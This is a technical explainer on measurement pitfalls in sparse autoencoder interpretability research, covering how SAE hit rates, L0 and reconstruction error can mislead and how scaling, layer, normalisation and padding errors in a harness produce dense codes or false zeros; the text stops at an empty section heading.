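# Measurement artefacts in sparse autoencoder research: dense codes, uninformative hit rates and zero results

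## What a sparse autoencoder measures and what a zero can mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that a person can inspect one at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used SAEs to decompose a one-layer language model and suggested, among other uses, monitoring a network for a specific feature. In experiments of this kind, which are now common, a researcher picks out the parts of an SAE that seem to stand for a concept, runs texts through the model, and counts how often those parts switch on. A count of zero may mean that the model was not representing the concept, that the SAE has no part for it, or that the researcher's code fed the SAE the wrong numbers.

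### From text to code

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer computes updates and adds them to the vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a token's vector after any given layer as the sum of its starting vector and every update so far from the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and the feed-forward blocks, which transform each token separately. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the model's activations at that layer. An SAE typically receives one vector per token from a single layer.

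The individual coordinates of that vector seldom mean much. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than the vector has coordinates by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it.

An SAE is an attempt to recover such directions. It has an encoder and a decoder:

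z = σ(Ex + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix E, adds a bias c, and applies a rule σ that sets most of the results to zero. This gives z, a list with many more entries than x. The decoder multiplies z by a matrix D and adds a bias b to give x̂, the reconstruction of x. Each entry of z belongs to one unit of the SAE, and each unit has its own column of D, which is a direction in activation space. Many papers also call these units "features". Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, call them latents to distinguish what the SAE has learned from what the model represents. The full set of latents with their directions is the dictionary, and the list z for one token is that token's code. A latent fires on a token when its entry in the code is above zero, and the number of latents that fire is the code's L0. Training favours both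 a small gap between x and x̂ and a small L0.

SAEs differ mainly in σ, the rule that decides which latents fire. ReLU keeps every positive value of Ex + c, and a penalty during training reduces how many there are. TopK keeps the k largest values on each token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k largest values across a training batch of n tokens, so one token may have more than k active latents and another fewer. After training, BatchTopK switches to a single fixed threshold. JumpReLU keeps a value if it exceeds a threshold set for that latent during training.

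### One vector by hand

A toy model has activations with three coordinates, and its SAE has five latents. Every entry of c is −0.5, and b is zero. As in a BatchTopK SAE after training, a latent fires when its value before the rule exceeds a fixed threshold, here 1. The activation is x = (3, 4, 2).

| Latent | Row of E | Direction in D | Value before the rule | Entry in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
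| 1 | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | −2.5 | 0 |

For latent 4 the sum is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.5 = 4.5. The code is (0, 0, 1.5, 4.5, 0), so L0 is 2. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its activation and adds the results: 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 0, 1) = (2.7, 3.6, 1.5). This falls short of the input by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so the squared error is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.5. With ReLU, latent 2 would also be active at 0.5, so L0 would be 3 and the squared error 0.35. With TopK and k = 1, only latent 4 would be active, and the squared error would be 4.25.

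The remaining measures need more than one token. Here are four, with the first as above:

| Token | Activation | Latents that fire | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4, 2) | 3 and 4 | (2.7, 3.6, 1.5) | 0.50 |
| B | (0, 0, 2) | 3 | (0, 0, 1.5) | 0.25 |
| C | (2, 0, 0) | 1 | (1.5, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| D | (3, 4, 0) | 4 | (2.7, 3.6, 0) | 0.25 |

Density is the share of tokens on which a latent fires. Here it is 50% for latents 3 and 4, 25% for latent 1, and zero for the other two. The average density always equals the average L0 divided by the number of latents, here 1.25 / 5, or 25%. Real dictionaries are far sparser, though some of their latents are dense. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines a dense latent as one active on more than 10% of tokens. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and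 Hu, 2025) studies a dictionary of about a million latents with an L0 of 107, so the average latent fires on roughly one token in 10,000.

Latents 2 and 5 don't fire on any of the four tokens, but a latent is called dead only if it never fires on a large sample of text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) counts a latent as dead only after it has not fired for 10 million tokens. Latent 2 would fire on the activation (0, 3, 0), which is not in this sample.

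The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the SAE's squared error by the squared error of always predicting the average activation. The average of the four vectors is (2, 2, 1), and their squared distances from it are 6, 9, 5 and 6, which sum to 26. The SAE's squared errors sum to 1.25. FVU is therefore 1.25 / 26, or about 0.048, and the SAE explains about 95% of the variance (papers compute this percentage in different ways).

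Splice loss is how much worse the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations at the chosen site and the later layers run on them. If the toy model's prediction loss were 2.00 with the original vectors and 2.15 with the reconstructions, the splice loss would be 0.15. Lieberum and colleagues use this as their primary measure of fidelity because FVU doesn't measure whether an error affects the rest of the model.

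The hit rate is the share of texts or tokens on which a chosen latent, or at least one of a chosen set, fires. It is two in four for latent 3, three in four for latents 1 and 3 together, and zero for latent 2. Yet the direction of latent 2 is exactly the second coordinate, which is 4 on tokens A and D, the largest number in the sample. Latent 4, which points mostly the same way, represents it instead. If the model used the second coordinate for some concept, that concept would be present in the activations and largely present in the reconstructions, even though the matching latent had a hit rate of zero.

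### The chain behind a hit

Seven conditions must hold for a concept to be counted as a hit. The last concerns the harness, which is the code around the SAE that loads the model, captures and scales the activations, encodes them and counts the hits.

| Link | A break that leaves a zero | What the zero is about |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the concept on this text | It does not | Model |
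| The representation is there at the layer read | It exists only at other layers | Model |
| It has a form that a latent can capture | It is curved, or spread over several directions | Model |
| The dictionary has a latent for it | Training never produced one | Dictionary |
| That latent fires | A more specific latent fires instead | Dictionary |
| The researcher finds the latent by its label | The label is wrong or too broad | Dictionary |
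| The harness counts it | The harness scales the activations wrongly | Harness |

A break at any link gives the same number. If, for illustration, each of the last six links held nine times in ten, a concept that the model does represent would register as a hit only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the time. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that a failed search does not show whether the fault lay in the chosen representation, the dictionary's constraints, its training data or the encoding step, and that an inactive latent does not mean the information is absent.

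### Zeros about the model

People usually want to test the first link. A break at the second or third link is also a fact about the model, but a narrower one. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways across several layers and components. A zero at layer 12 can therefore be correct for that layer even if the model represents the concept elsewhere.

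The third link depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activations and the concept's strength to the distance along that direction. An SAE can only represent concepts as directions. The weaker version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have this form, has decent support, since simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts from the activations and adding a concept's direction to them often changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. Barez and colleagues list many counterexamples to the stronger version, that all concepts have this form, and describe linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

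### Zeros about the dictionary

Whether a dictionary has a latent for a given concept depends partly on the dictionary's size and partly on chance. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that some of them carried information the smaller SAE had missed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across runs. A search that finds no latent for a concept might therefore find one after a second training run, even though the model is the same.

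That figure is probably less bad than it sounds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the latents that recur across runs carry most of the signal that matters for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface forms. This is reassuring for common concepts, but much less so for rare ones.

A latent can also fail to fire even when the feature it detects is present. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent that fires on Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, so its firing was good evidence of Arabic script. Its failure to fire was weaker evidence that the script was absent. In their random examples, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", and another Arabic-script latent fired in exactly those places. Researchers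 use the term absorption when a specific latent fires in place of a general one. For example, a latent for words that start with S may not fire on "short" because the dictionary has a separate latent for that word.

Tian and colleagues measured how often latents fail to fire on texts similar to those that activate them. They showed a language model texts on which a latent fires, had it write ten similar ones, and recorded the share on which the latent fired again, which they call its sensitivity. Among 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts and 23 (under 2%) on a fifth or fewer. But the sample excluded latents too rare to supply fifteen examples in two million tokens, along with those that failed on shortened versions of their own examples, which left only 2,061 of the original 10,000. These figures therefore leave out the rare latents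 that a search for an unusual concept would depend on.

Researchers need labels to find latents because nothing in SAE training ties a latent to a concept. SAEs are trained for reconstruction and sparsity, and their latents are numbered arbitrarily, so a researcher who wants the latent for sarcasm can't know its number in advance. *DECODE* (2026) points out that the usual dictionary of 16,384 to 262,144 latents is too large to read through. So researchers have a language model label each latent with a short description, usually based on texts on which the latent fires, and then search the descriptions.

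A description of this sort is a guess and can be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a latent that was described on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, as covering web development instructions. Texts written to fit that description did not activate the latent, which actually responded to the programming language Dart. Another latent was labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. A label can also fit too many latents, which *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) calls collision. This can happen even when a latent has a single clean meaning. If a latent does not activate on texts written from its label, it is hard to tell whether the label is bad or the latent is insensitive. Tian and colleagues left descriptions out of their method for that reason.

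### Zeros about the harness

A fault in the harness can be hard to notice because it may stop only some latents from firing. Suppose the code in the toy example halves every activation before encoding it. Token A becomes (1.5, 2, 1). Latent 4 now reaches 2.0 and still fires on both A and D, so the SAE seems to be working. But latent 3 reaches only 0.5 on tokens A and B, below the threshold of 1, so its hit rate drops from two in four to zero even though neither the model nor the dictionary has changed.

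### Why there is no answer key

No one has a list of the features a model has, so no one can check which of them the dictionary lacks. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call the lack of such a list a central obstacle to improving SAEs. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features at all.

Suppose activations are sparse combinations of fixed directions. Training identifies those directions only if it must arrive at the same set every time, apart from their order and scale. When the directions overlap heavily, as Barez and colleagues think likely in large language models, several different sparse combinations can produce the same activation, and we cannot tell from the activations alone which is right. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that if separate training runs disagree, they cannot all have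 recovered the true directions. The 30% agreement between runs is therefore a problem for treating a dictionary as the list of those directions.

Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, so nobody can work out what share of them a dictionary has missed. The closest alternative is to test SAEs on artificial data, where the features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 directions that they chose themselves. They recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents on this data, since real dictionaries also have fewer latents than the model has features. At that width, at most a quarter of the features can have their own latent. None of the SAE designs they tried recovered the features perfectly, even though the data had the linear form that SAEs assume.

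## First check: how many latents fire on each token

Counting the active latents on each token takes minutes and catches many faults in the harness. The publisher of an SAE usually states its average L0, the mean number of latents active per token. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, includes this figure in its file names. A harness should give a similar number if it feeds the SAE the kind of activations the SAE was trained on. If the number is very different, a zero result from the same harness is weak evidence about the model until the gap is explained.

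The first step is to encode a few thousand tokens of ordinary text and count the entries above zero in each token's code, recording each count with the token and its position. The next is to plot the counts as a histogram with a logarithmic axis before averaging them, because some may be in the tens and others in the thousands. The last is to find out how the publisher calculated the published figure. Lieberum and colleagues, who built Gemma Scope, averaged over 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens from the same kind of text as the training data, leaving out the special tokens that mark padding and the start and end of a sequence.

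### The Gemma Scope support thread

A question on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, shows why to plot the counts for each token before averaging them. The user, ShayanShamsi, had loaded a 16,384-latent SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with a published L0 of 68. Google had trained the SAE on the base model, which only continues text. ShayanShamsi ran it on the chat version, which Google had trained further to follow instructions, and posted how many latents fired on each of a prompt's 83 tokens.

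| Tokens | Active latents |
|---|---|
| First token | 5,245 |
| Other 82 tokens, range | 56 to 155 |
| Other 82 tokens, mean | about 105 |
| All 83 tokens, mean | about 167 |
| All 83 tokens, median | 105 |

The overall mean of 167 doesn't describe any token in the prompt. The first token alone adds 62 to it. Someone who saw only the mean would look for a fault that makes every code about two and a half times too dense, but there is no such fault here.

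Google replied that this is expected. Chat models generally have larger activation norms (the length of the activation vector), so more latents fire when the SAE comes from the base model. This fits the ordinary tokens, 76 of which have counts above 68, but does not explain the first token.

In the tutorial *Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from Gemma Scope*, Wu (2024) ran the base version of Gemma 2 2B on a 14-token prompt, using an SAE that Google had trained on the same model. The published L0 was 71. The first token had 7,017 active latents, or 43% of the dictionary, and the other 13 had 72 on average. The first token alone raised the mean over all 14 tokens to 568, even though the SAE matched the model.

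So the first token would probably have had thousands of active latents in the base model too. The likelier cause is that the SAE was never trained on the exceptionally long vectors that language models tend to give the first token, because Lieberum and colleagues left start tokens out of the training data. Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, norms were more than ten times larger at the first position than elsewhere. Leaving out start tokens is still common. The training data for *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), for example, also omit the first token of each context.

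Dropping the first token isn't always enough. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, the post that Google's reply cites, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) looked for tokens with outlying norms in three pairs of base and chat models. These made up less than 1% of tokens in every model. In Mistral 7B Instruct, about half were start tokens and nearly all the rest were newlines. The base-model SAE's average L0 on this model was 170 with the outliers included and 126 without them. The outliers were about 0.2% of tokens, so they must have averaged roughly 20,000 active latents each. Plotting each token's count of active latents against its norm and excluding the outliers by norm is therefore safer than dropping only the first token.

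### Whether 105 instead of 68 matters

The gap on the ordinary tokens remains, but the thread doesn't show whether the chat model caused it. The prompt itself might make more latents fire than usual. Running the same prompt through the base model would distinguish between the two explanations. Chat models do not always raise the count. Kissane and colleagues found that moving a base-model SAE to the chat model raised L0 from 95 to 126 for Mistral 7B but lowered it from 22 to 18 for Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

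Lieberum and colleagues tested the norm explanation more directly by rescaling the chat model's activations to have the same average norm as the base model's. L0 fell, as expected from Google's reply, but the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction error became very slightly worse. They also found that base-model SAEs raised the chat model's prediction loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model itself. I would therefore expect somewhat more spurious hits with a typical count of 105, but I would not discard the dictionary over it.

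The gap was much larger for the first version of Gemma 2B, where the base-model SAE's L0 rose from 39 on the base model to 219 on the chat model. Splicing in the SAE's reconstructions also raised the prediction loss from 3.13 to 10.12. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the weights of the two models. The simplest remedy now is to use an SAE made for the chat model. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every base-model SAE in the newer collection has a version fine-tuned for the chat model.

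The user in the thread also counted activations above 1 instead of above 0, so the true L0 is at least 105. Wu used the same cut-off and came within about one latent of the published figure, which suggests that few active values in that SAE lie between 0 and 1. This may not be true of other SAEs. Gao and colleagues scale every input to a length of 1 before encoding it, so most activations in their SAEs are probably below 1. Counting only activations above 1 could then give an L0 near zero for an SAE that is working normally.

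### How a scale error changes the code

Google's explanation is a case of a more general mechanism. A latent with encoder row e, bias c and threshold θ fires when

e·x + c > θ

If the harness multiplies the activation x by a factor s, the first term grows by that factor while c and θ stay the same. The latent now fires when

e·x > (θ − c) / s

Doubling the activations therefore has the same effect as halving the value that e·x must exceed. Halving the activations in the toy SAE had the same effect as doubling that value from 1.5 to 3. Latent 3 stopped firing because its e·x was only 2 before the halving, while latent 4 still fired.

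The effect on L0 can be very large because most latents are below their threshold on most tokens, and many are not far below. Suppose that e·x follows a standard normal distribution for every latent and that each one fires when it exceeds 3. The probability of that is 0.00135, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents has an average L0 of about 22. Changing only the scale gives:

| Scale of the activations | Value e·x must exceed | Share of latents that fire | L0 |
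|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.0000001% | 0.00002 |
| 0.9 | 3.33 | 0.04% | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.13% | 22 |
| 1.1 | 2.73 | 0.32% | 52 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 1,095 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 38% | 6,260 |

A scaling error can produce either a dense code or a false zero, depending on whether the scale is too large or too small. At double the correct scale, 50 times as many latents fire as should. At half the correct scale, a researcher would have to encode about 60,000 tokens to see a single latent fire.

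The same arithmetic makes the thread's numbers plausible. With the threshold set to give an L0 of 68, a 6% increase in scale raises L0 to 105. At ten times the scale, roughly what a first token might have, 38% of latents fire, compared with 32% in the thread and 43% in Wu's tutorial. The agreement is rough because a first token's vector also points in a different direction from the others.

A latent that detects something is near zero on most tokens and very high on a few, rather than normally distributed, so real counts should change less steeply than the table suggests. Halving the scale would remove weak activations and keep the strongest, so a latent for a faint concept could drop to zero while familiar latents still fire on obvious examples.

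Errors in practice can be much larger than a factor of two. During training, Lieberum and colleagues divided the activations by a constant C so that their mean squared norm was one. Before release, they multiplied the SAE's biases and thresholds by C so that users could feed in raw activations. Someone who reads about the training procedure and divides the raw activations by C sets s to 1/C. Raw norms vary by several orders of magnitude between parts of a model, so C can be large.

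### Why TopK hides the fault

All of this depends on a fixed threshold, as in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, or a BatchTopK SAE after training. A TopK SAE has no fixed threshold, so its L0 is k even if the activations are at double the correct scale or come from the wrong layer. L0 can fall below k only when fewer than k values are positive. Gao and colleagues set any negative values among the top k to zero, but report that this almost never happens for reasonable choices of k.

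If the toy SAE uses a TopK rule with k = 2, we learn little from the count. On token A, latents 3 and 4 have the largest values at normal, double and half scale, so L0 is 2 each time. L0 changes only at a much smaller scale, such as a tenth of normal, where latent 4 is exactly 0, latent 3 is −0.3 and no latent fires.

A fault in a TopK SAE changes which latents fire, but not how many. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes in a footnote that a newly active latent in such an SAE forces another one off. If a fault pushes irrelevant latents into the top k, the latent the researcher is looking for may lose its place, and its hit rate then falls to zero while L0 stays exactly as published. Activation sizes and reconstruction error are more useful checks here. The same applies to a BatchTopK SAE left in training mode, where counts vary between tokens but their average across the batch is fixed.

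### Dictionaries that training made dense

If the measured L0 matches the published figure, the harness is reproducing the publisher's conditions. The dictionary may still be poor, because one whose latents fire on almost every token will pass this check if its publisher reported an equally high L0.

In 2024 Gao and colleagues found dictionaries of this kind for GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 coordinates. An SAE can reduce its reconstruction error without finding sparse features, by learning the k directions along which the activations vary most. These directions resemble principal components. Nearly every token has some component along each of them, so the latents fire on a large share of all text. When k is small, these directions leave out too much of the activation. As k approaches the number of coordinates, the reconstruction error becomes comparable to that of a truly sparse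 solution.

To detect this, they averaged the density of the 768 densest latents. Densities across the whole dictionary sum to L0, so with k = 512 and 32,768 latents, evenly spread firing would give each latent a density of 1.6%, while firing confined to 768 latents would give those an average density of 67%. Their SAEs had many dense latents from around k = 256, especially at k = 512. The dictionaries at k = 512 were noticeably harder to interpret, and removing a single latent no longer had a sparse effect on the model's predictions.

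Most SAEs that people download today have an L0 far below the number of coordinates, so this failure is now mainly of historical interest. Dividing the published L0 by the number of coordinates is still a useful check before starting. For GPT-2 small, the failure began when this ratio was about a third.

### When the published L0 is itself wrong

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE trained with any other value learns the wrong directions. Researchers have usually treated L0 as a matter of preference, with a lower value giving simpler codes but more reconstruction error.

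Their simplest experiment uses five artificial features at right angles to one another, each active 40% of the time, so two are active on average. The first feature tends to occur together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When they started an SAE from this solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, it moved away, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first. When the first feature instead tended to be absent whenever the others were present, those latents gained a negative component of it.

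A small example shows why. Two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one latent can fire on each token. When both features are active, the activation is (1, 1). A correct latent, which points along the second feature, reconstructs (0, 1), for a squared error of 1. A mixed latent, which points halfway between the two features, reconstructs (1, 1) exactly. When only the second feature is active, the correct latent has no error and the mixed latent reconstructs (0.5, 0.5), for a squared error of 0.5. If the first feature is active on 80% of the second feature's tokens, the average error is 0.8 for the correct latent and 0.1 for the mixed one. In this example, the mixed latent has the lower average error whenever the first feature is active on more than a third of the second feature's tokens.

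The same thing happened with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary containing exactly the correct directions had 4.88. Anyone choosing between them by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training will not settle on it, wherever it starts.

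If L0 is too high, by contrast, the SAE can reconstruct the activations well in several ways, and training may settle on one that mixes features. In the 50-feature model, an SAE with an L0 of 18 still learned many latents correctly, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. But *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a blog post on a similar model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5, reports slightly broken latents at an L0 of 6 and mostly broken ones at 8. Damage from a low L0 still seems harder to repair. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training at an L0 of 20 and lowered it to the correct 11, the SAE recovered the features, but when they began at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

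No one knows the true L0 of a real language model, so their evidence there is indirect. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0, and measured the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latent directions. Mixing should raise this average, because latents that share a component of the same feature point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0. In both language models, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers that used only a few latents were tested on more than 100 tasks, and they also performed best at an L0 of around 200.

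The evidence against a low L0 is stronger than the evidence for any exact value. For layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the overlap is nearly flat across a wide range of L0 values above 200, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. At layer 12, the overlap was lowest at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK SAEs but between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. They also suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others, so it is doubtful that one value can be right for a whole dictionary. Their artificial features are also linear, which real features may not be.

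Even so, the result matters for anyone using a public dictionary, since most of the SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100, including the one in Wu's tutorial, at 71. Its count on ordinary tokens matches the published figure almost exactly, but if the correct value for that layer is also near 200, many of its latents are probably mixtures. A latent that combines a concept with whatever tends to accompany it may not fire when the concept appears alone, and a latent with a negative component may not fire when the concept appears in an unusual context. Gemma Scope includes SAEs with different L0 values for each layer and dictionary size, so a researcher who gets a zero result from a very sparse SAE can repeat the search with a denser one from the same layer without training anything.

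## Second check: whether the dictionary was loaded and fed correctly

A harness can reproduce the published L0 and still feed the SAE activations that differ from those it was trained on. In 2024 two researchers ran the same SAEs through different code and got nearly the same L0, but one concluded that the SAEs barely disturbed the model's predictions and the other that they ruined them. The two researchers suspected most of the things that can go wrong between the model and the SAE, so this section explains those before turning to the dispute.

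### What comes with the weights

Many researchers load SAEs through SAELens, an open-source Python library for training and running them. According to SAELens' *Usage Guide*, a loaded SAE records its model's name, the number of coordinates it takes, its context size (the length of its training texts) and its hook point. A hook point is a named place in the model where code can read or replace activations. If the publisher trained the SAE with SAELens, a configuration file lists the other training settings, according to SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*. The most important settings for encoding are whether the SAE expects rescaled activations and whether its encoder first subtracts the decoder bias.

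The user has to supply the right model with the right weights, the tokens and the activations from the hook point, and decide which positions to count. SAELens catches few mistakes. Its encoding function accepts any array with the right number of coordinates, and the example on its home page uses random numbers. Before version 6, the standard loading function also returned the settings as a separate item. It now returns only the SAE, so users have to look for the settings.

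### Wrong capture point

The residual stream has the same number of coordinates at every layer, so reading the wrong layer causes no error message. It is easy to be off by one because the vector after block 7 is also the vector before block 8, and an SAE's label may use either name. TransformerLens, the model-inspection library that much of SAELens relies on, calls the output of block 1 of GPT-2 "blocks.1.hook_resid_post", while Hugging Face's code calls the block itself "transformer.h.1". Entry 0 in Hugging Face's list of hidden states is the input to block 0, so entry 12 is the input to block 12, and an SAE trained on that block's output needs entry 13.

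Neighbouring layers have similar activation vectors, so latents for obvious features may still fire when the dictionary is fed from the wrong layer, while latents for fainter features stop firing. The quickest test is to encode the same text using activations from the stated hook point and from the ones on either side. FVU should be lowest at the stated hook point.

### Weights that the library has altered

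By default, TransformerLens rewrites some of a model's weights when loading it, to make the model easier to analyse. SAELens' maintainers advise against this for most SAEs, because most publishers train on the original activations. They recommend a loading function that skips the processing.

One of these changes removes the average of the coordinates from everything a block writes to the residual stream. In GPT-2 this has no effect on the predictions, because each block subtracts that average from its input anyway. But an SAE reads the residual stream directly. In the toy example from the first section, token A was (3, 4, 2), with an average of 3, so the altered model would produce (0, 1, −1). The largest value before the rule is applied is then 0.5, for latents 2 and 5, which is below the threshold of 1, so the code is empty.

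Checking the model's loss therefore can't detect this fault. A better test is to run one sentence through both TransformerLens and plain Hugging Face code and check that the activations differ by no more than rounding error. If the publisher trained the SAE on altered weights, the harness needs the same alteration.

### Missing or doubled normalisation

Training code often rescales activations so that the same settings work at every layer. Whether users must also rescale them depends on the publisher. SAELens folds its estimated scaling factor into the SAE's weights at the end of training, so users supply raw activations. OpenMOSS, which maintains another SAE library, also writes the average norm of the training data into the SAE's parameters. *BatchTopK sparse autoencoder over BrainLM token activations*, an SAE for a model of brain recordings, comes with a mean and a scale in the same file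 as the weights, and users must subtract the mean and divide by the scale before encoding. Omitting a needed factor or applying it twice causes a scale error, which may make the code dense or almost entirely zero.

Some SAEs instead use layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each token's vector to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Applying it twice is almost harmless because the second pass changes very little, but omitting it is harmful. The reconstruction is also in normalised units, so the harness must reverse the normalisation before comparing the reconstruction with the original activation. Otherwise, the FVU will be very high even if the code is good.

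dams2005, in *olmo-3-7b-think-saes*, publishes SAEs of both kinds for one model, and only one kind needs normalised input. The layer-31 SAE for raw activations uses TopK with k = 128, so its L0 would probably be 128 with either input. For any SAE, the quickest test is to encode a few hundred tokens with the normalisation applied zero times, once and twice, and compare the FVU.

### Decoder bias

The encoder in the first section multiplies the activation x by E directly. Some SAEs subtract the decoder bias b first:

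z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

Bussmann and colleagues' paper on BatchTopK omits the subtraction of b, but the formula in their earlier blog post, *BatchTopK*, includes it. Each version works only with weights trained for it. If an SAE needs the subtraction and the harness omits it, the value for a latent with encoder row e is wrong by e·b. Unlike a scale error, this error varies in sign between latents.

For example, take a version of the toy SAE with b = (0, 0, 2) and an encoder that subtracts it. Latent 3 should fire when the third coordinate is above 3.5, and latent 5 when it is below 0.5. Without the subtraction, these thresholds become 1.5 and −1.5. If the third coordinate is usually around 2, latent 3 fires on ordinary tokens and latent 5 almost never fires. L0 might hardly change, because the extra firings of latent 3 offset the missing firings of latent 5.

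The configuration normally shows which encoder is right. If it is missing, a researcher can try both encoders and compare the FVU, but should do so on several SAEs from the same publisher, because testing only one gave the wrong answer in the GPT-2 dispute.

### Start tokens and padding

Many models expect a special token at the start of every text. Without it, the first ordinary word gets the unusually large vector that models tend to produce at the first position. A latent for that word may then fail to fire, or thousands of unrelated latents may fire. The vectors of later tokens change too, because attention blocks draw on the first position. This matters most for short prompts. The start token may also be duplicated if a chat template inserts one and the tokenizer then adds another.

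SAELens records whether training used a start token, but its tutorial notebooks read that setting from the wrong place until the maintainers corrected them in October 2025, according to SAELens' *Releases* (2025). Printing the first few tokens of a prompt shows whether the start token is missing or doubled.

Gemma Scope's SAEs activate thousands of latents on the start token, but not every SAE does. Bussmann and colleagues found that a BatchTopK SAE for GPT-2 small activated very few there, presumably because its training data included start tokens and these tokens carry little information.

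Padding is the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long. The model produces a vector for every padding token, and the harness includes these vectors in its counts unless they are filtered out. Suppose a batch contains one text of 10 tokens and another of 100. With padding, the batch has 200 positions, 90 of which are filler. A latent that fires on 11 of the 110 real tokens and on no padding has a hit rate of 10%, but the harness reports 5.5%. Counting padding can also make the prediction loss misleadingly low, since filler is easy to predict. If the padding comes before the text and the code does not mask it, the real tokens' activations change as well.

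The test is to encode a short text alone, then in a batch with longer ones. Its tokens should have the same codes both times, apart from rounding.

### BatchTopK without its threshold

This test also detects a BatchTopK SAE that is still in training mode, where whether a latent fires on one text depends on the other texts in the batch. With k = 1 and a batch of two tokens, the toy SAE keeps the two largest values in the batch. On token A, latent 4 has a value of 4.5 and latent 3 has 1.5. If the other token is D, where latent 4 also has a value of 4.5, the SAE keeps both values of latent 4, and latent 3 does not fire on A. If the other token is (0, 0, 1), latent 3 does fire on A. A researcher can therefore miss a weakly active concept because its text was batched with texts that produce larger activations.

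The remedy is to use the fixed threshold, which Bussmann and colleagues calculate by averaging the smallest positive activation in each batch over many batches. In their blog post, this gave slightly better reconstructions than the batch rule. SAELens saves BatchTopK SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs with the threshold included, so the fault is mainly a risk for people who load the weights with their own code. The BrainLM publisher stores the threshold for the same reason. Ordinary TopK is not a safe substitute when the threshold is missing, since Bussmann and colleagues got poor results when they swapped the two rules.

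### Low precision

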